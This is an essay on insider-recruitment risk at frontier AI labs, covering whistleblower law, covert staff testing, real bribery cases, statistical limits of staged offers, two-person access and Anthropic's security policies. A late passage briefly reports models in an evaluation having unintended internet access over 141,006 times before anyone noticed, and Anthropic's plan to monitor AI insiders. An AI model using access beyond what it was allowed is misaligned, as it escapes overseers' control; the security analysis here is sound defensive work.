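California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act itself. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone at the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the Act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably doesn't protect an engineer who maintains the code repository.

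An older rule, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects nearly all employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to a superior. It also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes that an employee may make such a report. If a covert tester notes that an engineer seems to be thinking of going to the authorities, and her managers then move her to duller work, she could argue that the move was retaliation.

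Lax security isn't always illegal, so neither rule fully covers complaints like those at OpenAI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, so an employee who reports that her lab ignores its framework is reporting a breach of the Act. An employee who complains that too many people can read about training methods may not be protected.

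The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the two senators who asked labs how many Chinese nationals they employ, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect people who report dangers to public safety or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

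The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as staff. The EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. People can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report or reveals a whistleblower's identity.

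### Pretexts that testers should not use

If a tester poses as a reporter, some staff will talk, and the rest will soon hear about the test. When a real reporter or official later writes to them, staff will wonder whether their employer sent the message. The table lists the pretexts that do the most damage.

| The tester poses as | What an employee might lawfully do with a real one | What could go wrong |
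|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Discuss pay and conditions, or in the EU sometimes a public danger | The lab learns who criticises it, and staff stop answering reporters |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Report a breach of the law | The lab intercepts a report meant for the authorities, and the tester may commit a crime by impersonating an official |
| Union organiser | Ask about joining or forming a union | American labour law forbids employers to spy on organising |
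| AI safety group or whistleblowers' lawyer | Ask whether a worry is worth reporting, and how | The lab learns what someone is about to report before she has protected herself |

Foreign intelligence officers can pose as journalists, so a lab that rules out this pretext will leave a gap in its tests. It can cover the gap by running announced training and giving staff a way to check who is contacting them, such as calling the newspaper or agency on its published number. Testers posing as academics or headhunters can test almost the same habits without imitating a lawful channel for complaints.

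Even a tester posing as an academic may hear things she shouldn't pass on. Suppose she asks a harmless question about evaluation methods, and the engineer replies that his managers hid a worrying result. She should change the subject, leave his remark out of her report and, after the test, tell him which channels he can use to raise his concern. If he had offered to sell a secret instead, she would need to tell an investigator.

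### Whether advance notice is enough

Advocates can reply that staff in other sensitive jobs put up with testing as long as they know about it beforehand. Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000) reported that random polygraphs were routine at the FBI, the CIA and the Secret Service. The Redmond panel thought the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and breaks codes, was the best comparison for the weapons laboratories. The agency's mathematicians resembled the laboratories' scientists, but they had accepted security rules and the polygraph as "givens" from their first day.

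Advance notice alone can't explain the difference, because the weapons scientists also knew about the tests beforehand and many still resented them. The mathematicians knew the conditions when they took their jobs, whereas the Department of Energy changed the conditions for people who had spent years building careers there. The mathematicians' example also leaves out everyone who turned down the agency because of the polygraph, so it can't show a lab how many researchers it would lose.

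Most AI researchers are in the same position as the weapons scientists, since they joined labs that did not send them fake recruiters. Adding the tests only to new employees' contracts would leave out the longest-serving staff, who often have the most access, for years. These employees would be more likely to agree to the tests if executives agreed to take them first. There is at least as much reason to test executives, since someone hid the recorder at OpenAI in their conference room.

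## What reports of real approaches reveal about staff resistance

Some evidence about how employees respond to bribes comes from real approaches by criminals and foreign services. Most of the well-documented recent cases involve criminals seeking money rather than states seeking secrets. In two of these cases the person approached told his employer, and in two others insiders gave the criminals what they asked for.

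### A Tesla employee and a BBC reporter

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov sent a WhatsApp message to a man in Nevada whom he had met in 2016, and proposed a visit. The FBI affidavit in *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) calls the man's employer only "Victim Company A", but Elon Musk later acknowledged that it was Tesla, according to AP's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot*. Fortune (2020) reported that the employee was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record.

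Kriuchkov spent three days with the employee and his friends. He drove them to Lake Tahoe, paid for nearly everything and tried to stay out of photographs. On 3 August, in a bar, he stacked their two phones at arm's length and offered the employee $500,000 to install malware on the company's network so that Kriuchkov's group could steal data and demand a ransom. He told the employee to keep the proposal secret, but the employee reported it to the company's security office. The company called the FBI, and by 7 August agents were watching and recording the next meeting.

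The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) gives the promised payment as $1 million. The employee named that figure at the recorded meeting, after he had started working with the FBI. The group agreed to it but kept putting off an advance payment. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles on 22 August, and he later pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation.

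The employee is the kind of person screening by origin would single out, and he was loyal. According to the affidavit, he cooperated out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company, and asked for neither money nor help with his immigration status. But he reported the approach only once the request was plainly criminal. Until then, an old acquaintance was visiting and he had nothing obvious to report, so a test that sends staff messages from strangers would not have reproduced what made his situation hard.

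Joe Tidy, who reports on cybercrime for the BBC, describes in *'You'll never need to work again'* how someone claiming to represent a ransomware gang called Medusa contacted him on the messaging app Signal in July 2025. The recruiter offered him 15 percent of any ransom for access to his work laptop, then raised the offer to 25 percent and promised to deposit half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a guarantee.

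Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along for three days. He was planning to speak to the BBC's security experts the next morning when the gang lost patience and bombarded his phone with login requests, hoping he would accept one. He called the security team only after the requests began, and it disconnected him from the BBC's systems as a precaution. He later got his access back, with extra protections.

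As a journalist, Tidy had a professional reason to keep talking, so his behaviour is weak evidence of what an accountant or an engineer would do. But his account shows that telling a manager can differ from telling the people who can stop an attack. His editor knew about the approach for days before the security team did. A lab that measured only whether someone eventually reported an approach would count this as a success despite the delay.

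### Bribed support staff and a security firm's insider

Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, received a ransom demand on 11 May 2025 from someone who had obtained customers' names, addresses, identity documents and account histories. In its filing to investors, Coinbase (2025) said the attacker had apparently paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to collect the data. In the preceding months, the company had caught them through its security monitoring opening records without a business reason, and had dismissed them. It did not conclude that the incidents were part of a single campaign until it received the ransom demand. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

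*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a civil complaint against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the support staff. The complaint alleges that a worker at a TaskUs centre in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024, that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. Coinbase's overseas agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so 25 photographs would have brought in more than a year's pay.

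The complaint also alleges that TaskUs dismissed 226 people because the conspiracy was so widespread that the company could not identify everyone involved. TaskUs disputes this, says that only two of its employees stole data, and alleges that Coinbase employees were involved too. No court has decided between these accounts. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

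Low pay can't be the whole explanation for insiders who sell access, because the next case involved a leading cybersecurity company. CrowdStrike dismissed an insider in October 2025, according to Information Age. The company said an internal investigation had found that he "shared pictures of his computer screen externally". A hacking group posted the pictures and reportedly claimed to have paid $25,000 for data and access to CrowdStrike's systems. Arghire, in *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, notes that CrowdStrike denied its systems were compromised and that it is unclear whether the man was an employee or a contractor. The $25,000 figure comes from the hackers, who had also claimed, falsely according to CrowdStrike, to have broken in through a supplier.

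In both cases the employer learned about the insiders from its own monitoring or investigation, not from a colleague who had turned down the same offer. Some colleagues may have turned it down, but neither company has said how many people the criminals approached, so even a full list of the bribed support staff would not show what share of those approached accepted.

### Why public cases can't be added up

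An approach usually becomes public because the target reported it and somebody was arrested, or because the employer discovered a theft. Public cases therefore leave out people who ignored an approach without reporting it, and insiders who haven't been caught. Omitting the first group understates staff resistance and omitting the second overstates it, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Two recruiters claimed that other employees had been willing to help. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that each company his group had attacked earlier had an insider who installed the software, and that one of them still worked there three and a half years later. Tidy's contact told him, "You'd be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access." Both recruiters were trying to persuade a nervous target that other people had agreed and got away with it, so they had a strong reason to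 exaggerate. Kriuchkov also let slip that another project had collapsed because its insider failed, which is slightly better evidence because it didn't help his pitch.

### Counting suspicious contacts

The reports that American defence contractors must file are a more systematic source than news stories. eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the federal rules for companies that handle classified information, require contractors to report any attempt to draw information out of a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting one. This applies whatever the nationality of the person making contact. Contractors must also promptly report suspected espionage in writing to the nearest FBI field office. The duty concerns employees cleared for classified work, so it would not cover most researchers at an AI lab, even one with a few classified contracts.

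Contractors usually report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees about 13,000 facilities. Its director said it received more than 32,000 suspicious-contact reports in 2024 and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to ALXnow (2025), a local news site in Virginia. Another DCSA official, quoted by the US Air Force's Air University, gave figures of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. By these figures, between 9 and 17 percent of reports are serious or credible, depending on the official and perhaps on the year.

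These numbers are large, but the total number of approaches is unknown. Contractors' staff would be very alert if they reported 32,000 of 40,000 approaches, but if they received 400,000, they reported only 8%. ALXnow called the 2024 total a surge, which could mean more approaches, more careful staff or both.

The agency's efforts to improve reporting make the trend harder to interpret. In January 2026 DCSA launched a campaign urging companies to encourage staff to file more reports (DCSA 2026). If it works, the total will rise even if no foreign service changes its behaviour. In the same release, DCSA said adversaries were shifting towards human-focused methods. Submitting a résumé was the most common method at 28 percent of reported attempts, followed by paid consultations and other uses of experts at 21 percent. These percentages cover only what companies notice and record. A suspicious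 résumé arrives in an office that keeps records, but an employee befriended by another parent at a playground has to decide for herself whether anything suspicious has happened.

Government inspections are unlikely to fill the gap soon. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities, and that the agency's computer system lacks the tools to identify risks and regional trends easily.

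Britain has concentrated on approaches through professional networking sites such as LinkedIn. MI5 and its partners launched a campaign called Think Before You Link in April 2021, when officials said that fake profiles had approached at least 10,000 Britons over five years. An app followed in 2022 to help people recognise such profiles. In October 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covered several hostile states and the second only China. Publicity may also have helped MI5 find approaches that it would once have missed.

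### Estimating the approaches nobody reports

A lab could correct its own count of approaches by finding out what share of them its staff report. Software engineers have long used a similar method, planting known errors in a program and counting how many the testers find.

Suppose staff agree in advance that they may receive an occasional harmless test contact during the year. A tester using an invented name writes to 20 of them, asks an ordinary question about their field, and never offers anything. The only thing the test asks of them is a report. The security team keeps its own list of these contacts so that it can separate them from the real ones, and it records only how many come back. If staff report 8 of the 20, their reporting rate is 40 percent. If they also file 30 reports of genuine approaches that year, the estimated number of approaches is

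30 ÷ (8/20) = 75,

which implies that about 45 went unreported.

Twenty test contacts give only a rough estimate of the reporting rate. With eight of the 20 reported, the true rate could plausibly be between about 22 and 61 percent, so the 30 genuine reports could represent roughly 50 to 135 approaches. The table shows how the range narrows with 100 tests and how the method can correct a misleading trend.

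| Test contacts reported | Genuine reports | Estimated approaches | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 30 | 75 | 50 to 135 |
| 40 of 100 | 30 | 75 | 60 to 97 |
| 60 of 100, a year later | 45 | 75 | 65 to 90 |

Genuine reports rise by half between the last two rows because staff report a larger share of the same number of approaches. A security chief who looked only at the count might wrongly tell the board that foreign interest in the lab had surged. The ranges account for chance variation in the test contacts but not in the genuine ones, so the real uncertainty is a little wider.

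The security team also has to decide which reported approaches were genuine. If half of the 30 turned out to be from honest academics who had been awkward, the estimate would fall to about 38.

The calculation assumes that staff report real and test contacts equally often. An explicit offer of $500,000 is more memorable than a polite question, so staff may report it more often, which would make the estimate too high. A skilled recruiter who has spent months becoming a friend is harder to recognise than a tester's single message, so staff may report him less often. If staff reported real approaches at half the test rate, 30 reports would mean 150 approaches instead of 75. Staff who agree to receive tests may also be more conscientious than colleagues who decline, and using their rate for everyone would make the estimate too low.

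The assumption almost certainly fails for coerced staff, because no harmless test can reproduce the fear that keeps them quiet. If someone threatened five people at the lab and none of them spoke up, the lab would still have 30 reports and an estimate of 75, the same as if nobody had been threatened. A lab should present the result as an estimate of ordinary approaches, excluding coercion, although anonymous surveys might pick up a few of the missing cases.

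The estimate also doesn't show what happened in the 45 unreported approaches. Most of those people probably ignored the message, but some may have answered a question or two, and one may have accepted money. From the estimate, the lab would know what share of approaches goes unreported, which would help it decide whether to spend more on the reporting system.

### What labs disclose and share

No frontier lab appears to publish how many approaches its staff report, or what share of all approaches they report. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company has a security team with experience of insider risk, according to Mint, but gave no figures. Labs have an understandable reason not to publish a count, since a foreign service could use it to work out how many of its approaches went unnoticed. They could avoid most of that risk by publishing only the share of test contacts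 that staff reported.

Coinbase went a little further than the labs after its breach. It told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that it had increased spending on "simulating similar security threats to find failure points in any internal system". The wording suggests tests of its systems and controls, and leaves unclear whether anyone would approach staff.

A lab can call the FBI, as Tesla did, and FBI Director Kash Patel has described protecting AI secrets as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The federal partnerships of June 2026 may add shared threat intelligence. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share with each other information about threats and vulnerabilities, though it is unclear whether that covers cases such as a stranger befriending an engineer.

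Coinbase had evidence of individual thefts for months before it recognised them as one campaign, even though they all took place inside its own systems. A recruiter who writes to two engineers at each of five labs may produce only one report at each, which that lab's security team could reasonably dismiss as a nuisance. If the labs compared the sender's name, cover story and questions, leaving out the engineers' names, they could see that the five reports described the same person.

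## Whether insider-recruitment risk can be measured

If labs pooled their reports of approaches, they would know more about who was trying to recruit their staff, but they still couldn't say how likely a recruiter was to succeed. The number of approaches doesn't measure that risk, because one lab could get 75 a year and lose nothing while another gets five and loses its model weights.

### Three quantities

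The risk depends on three quantities. Let A be the number of approaches in a year, p the chance that any one of them succeeds, and D the average damage that a recruited employee does before the lab stops her. Then

expected loss in a year = A × p × D.

A lab can estimate A from planted test contacts and learn a good deal about D by having a volunteer play a recruited employee. Nobody has a comparable method for p, and surveys can't reliably detect a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

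In the earlier example of planted contacts, the estimate was 75 approaches a year, with a range of about 50 to 135, so the lab would know A to within a factor of three. But p, the chance that an approach succeeds, might be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 100. At 75 approaches a year, the low end means about one successful recruitment every 133 years, and the high end means slightly more than one a year. Most of the uncertainty in the number of recruitments therefore comes from p.

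Counting past cases doesn't help much in measuring the risk, partly because organisations disagree about whom to count. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, which makes insiders a small minority. They note that the British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it switched to one that covers everyone with authorised access. Under that change, an organisation with 1,000 staff and one spy went from having one insider to having 1,000. Martin and Mercer also consider personnel security immature compared with cyber security, and say many of its practices have little evidence behind them.

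### What 200 refusals rule out

Suppose a lab makes a staged offer to 200 randomly chosen employees, leaving aside the legal problems, and nobody accepts. If each person had a chance p of accepting, the chance of 200 refusals would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before such a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time:

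(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0149.

The lab can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of its staff would accept that offer. (Dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives nearly the same answer.)

A test in which staff refuse all 200 approaches is less reassuring than it sounds, because the true success rate could still be 1.5 percent. At that rate, 200 refusals in a row happen only 5 percent of the time, so a recruiter who makes 200 further approaches has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A bigger test has the same limitation. After 1,000 refusals, the lab can't rule out a rate at which 1,000 further approaches would very probably include a success, and the attacker may need only one.

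The 95 percent figure is a worst case, and a forecast would depend on what the lab believed before the test. A lab that had thought every acceptance rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should conclude afterwards that the next 200 approaches have about a 50 percent chance of including at least one success. A lab that started with more confidence in its staff would get a lower figure, but much of the reassurance would come from that starting assumption.

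The table shows how many refusals a lab would need to get the risk down, assuming 75 real approaches a year.

| People tested, with nobody accepting | Highest acceptance rate the lab can't rule out | Chance that at least one of 75 approaches succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 98% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Testing the same 200 people 15 times gives a lab less information than testing 3,000 people once each, because someone who refuses a fake offer in March will probably refuse a similar one in April.

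The calculation also treats real approaches as random, but recruiters choose their targets. Suppose two of a lab's 500 employees would accept an offer. A random sample of 200 has a 36 percent chance of including neither. A recruiter who has spent months finding out who is in debt might approach only those two and succeed both times. The chance of success therefore depends on both the staff's loyalty and the recruiter's choice of targets, while a random test measures only the average response to one offer.

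### Why a state's offer would do better

Testing more people reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a lure that is too weak. If a state's offer worked five times as often as the tester's, to use an invented figure, the 1.5 percent limit would become about 7.4 percent, and at that rate at least one of 75 approaches would almost certainly succeed. To find the real factor, a lab would have to make offers as good as a state's and threats as frightening.

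Research on lie detectors has the same weakness. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council report behind the National Academies' verdict on screening polygraphs, drew on 57 studies, most of them of invented crimes. In the controlled experiments, lying almost never had consequences as serious as in real life. The council concluded that the studies almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in the field. A staged offer probably makes staff look more loyal than they are, for much the same reason.

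Staff who know about the tests may also refuse an offer only because they suspect it is staged. Their caution protects the lab until a recruiter proves he is real by doing something no tester would do, such as paying an engineer a large sum in advance or sending her a photograph of her father's house. If the lab has promised never to threaten its staff, she will know the threat is real. She should be able to rely on that promise, but it means that her conduct in the tests shows little about how she would respond to a real threat.

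### Finding ten spies among 10,000 employees

A lab might want to know which employees are a danger, rather than estimate a rate. The National Research Council considered an example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, take a test more accurate than the council thought the polygraph could be. Examiners can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
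|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the suspicious setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. On the strict setting, few people fail, but eight spies pass and keep their jobs.

The main problem is the low base rate. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a less accurate test catches half of the liars. If investigators give it to criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty. If an employer gives it to a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, only 0.4 percent of those who fail are guilty. This is a strong reason for a lab to limit tests of individuals to people it already has grounds to suspect.

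The council says that its figures apply to any test of similar accuracy, which would include an approach by a fake recruiter. An ambiguous consulting offer would work like the suspicious setting, because many loyal engineers would accept it. An explicit bribe would probably work like the strict setting. Few loyal people would agree to sell a file, but someone already working for a foreign service would probably refuse too, because they don't need a second buyer and have good reason to be careful.

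An employer also couldn't tell from the number of failures whether there were any spies. On the suspicious setting, a workforce with no spies would produce about 1,600 failures and one with ten would produce 1,606, but the total would typically vary by about 37 by chance.

Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen healthy people, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow a positive result. The council knew of no such test to follow a failed polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. A lab also has no reliable way to check the result when an employee fails a test with a fake recruiter.

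The council thought that screening could deter people even if it rarely caught anyone, but that the deterrent would be much weaker if everyone knew that nobody failed. A lab that announced that all 200 of its tests had ended in refusal might therefore make its next round of tests less useful.

### What two-person access changes

A lab that can't measure the risk of its staff being recruited can still make theft require more than one person. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes this kind of two-party control as necessary for advanced AI.

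Suppose 60 people can take part in opening the weights. A foreign service approaches all of them, and each has about a 1.5 percent chance of yielding, the rate that 200 refusals couldn't rule out. The chance that at least one yields is 59 percent. If opening the weights takes any two of the 60 together, the chance that at least two yield is 22 percent.

The lab can improve on this by drawing the pair at random for each session. Sixty people can form 1,770 pairs, so two recruits would have about a 13 percent chance of working together at least once in 250 sessions.

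These figures assume that each person decides independently, but coordinated coercion breaks that assumption. Suppose both engineers in a pair have parents in the same city, and the same officers visit both families in the same week. The table assumes a 1.5 percent chance that the first engineer yields, and the pressure that makes one yield will probably work on the other.

| Chance that the second engineer yields if the first has | Chance that both yield |
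|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent) | 1 in 4,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 670 |
| 50% | 1 in 130 |
| 100% | 1 in 67 |

If the second engineer is certain to follow the first, she adds no protection. No lab can measure how likely she is to follow, because it would have to coerce two people to find out. A lab could lower the risk by never pairing people whose families live under the same government, but that would mean assigning work by origin, which brings legal problems. Choosing the second person from another team or office is easier to defend, and it also helps protect against a recruited manager ordering two of her own staff to open the weights.

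### What Anthropic promises about insiders

Anthropic has been cautious about promising protection against recruited staff. In May 2025 it amended a policy footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Until then the policy had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised controls against basic insider risk. When the company applied the standard to its model Claude Opus 4 that month, it described the security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors".

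The exclusion covers the insiders who Martin and Mercer think can do the greatest harm, those recruited and directed by a capable outside organisation such as a foreign intelligence service. But a company that can't tell how its staff would respond to a state is right not to claim that it can stop one.

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. One recommendation applies once AI can do the work of top research teams or dramatically speeds up AI progress. A developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Another recommendation covers theft of model weights by the most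 capable states, so both apply to an engineer whom such a state recruits to steal weights.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and fund ambitious security research. It also intends to log all critical AI development and use AI systems to search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. In its summary of these plans, the company doesn't promise to withstand an employee recruited by a state.

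Logging everything helps only if somebody notices what the logs contain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for work they had not been assigned. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raised a similar doubt about the company's monitoring of its AI systems, noting that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

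### What an outsider could certify

Anthropic has promised to have a third party review its policy about once a year, but the review will check only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked. The company also regularly publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Outside reviewers must comment on a report if it covers models that have passed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

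The public documents contain little information about insiders. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 100 pages, including an appendix of about two pages on the security of model weights. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic says it removed some details from the public version partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, so only a verifier with access to the full documents and the systems could check much. The table shows which claims such a verifier could support.

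| Claim | Could an outside verifier certify it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can open the weights alone | Yes, by inspecting the systems and trying |
| Security staff notice a volunteer's theft within two days | Yes, for the roles and methods tested |
| Staff report 40% of test contacts | Yes, with a margin of error |
| Recruiters made about 75 approaches last year | Roughly, and leaving out coercion |
| Fewer than 1.5% of staff would accept a state's offer | No, only that fewer than that would accept the tester's |
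| Nobody on the staff works for a foreign service | No |
| Nobody on the staff is under threat | No |

A verifier should describe the test rather than the character of the staff, because others can check a statement like "None of 200 employees accepted a $5,000 offer in March" but not one like "Staff are resistant to foreign recruitment". The verifier also needs some independence, since a firm that wants the lab's business next year has a reason to pick an offer that everyone will refuse. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would help here, because they exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and discourage the use of teams that depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies.

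### Whether a rough number is better than none

A security chief has to divide her budget even if nobody can measure p, and she can at least write down her guess so that colleagues can challenge it. RAND did this with its feasibility scores, which are rounded averages of experts' opinions. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so each score may rest on a few opinions.

The National Research Council also thought that rough limits were possible. It accepted that nobody knows the base rate in screening, but noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the rate would be 1 in 10,000. A lab that hires quickly and vets lightly shouldn't assume that its staff are as reliable as FBI agents, but it can use 1 in 10,000 as a plausible lower end for its range.

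A lab can make some decisions even if it has only a wide range of estimates for p, the chance that a recruitment approach succeeds. Suppose losing the weights would cost the lab $5 billion, any recruited employee could take them, and recruiters make 75 approaches a year. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about $37 million a year. If p is 1.5 percent, it is more than $3 billion. A two-person rule that halved the loss for $5 million a year would be worth buying in either case, so the lab can introduce it without knowing p precisely.

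The same range runs from roughly one recruitment a year to less than one a century, which is too wide to help a lab decide whether it is secure enough to train a more dangerous model. A single figure from the middle would hide that width. The council warned that agencies overconfident in a weak screening test could relax their other precautions, and a board that sees only "1.5 percent" could easily make the same mistake.
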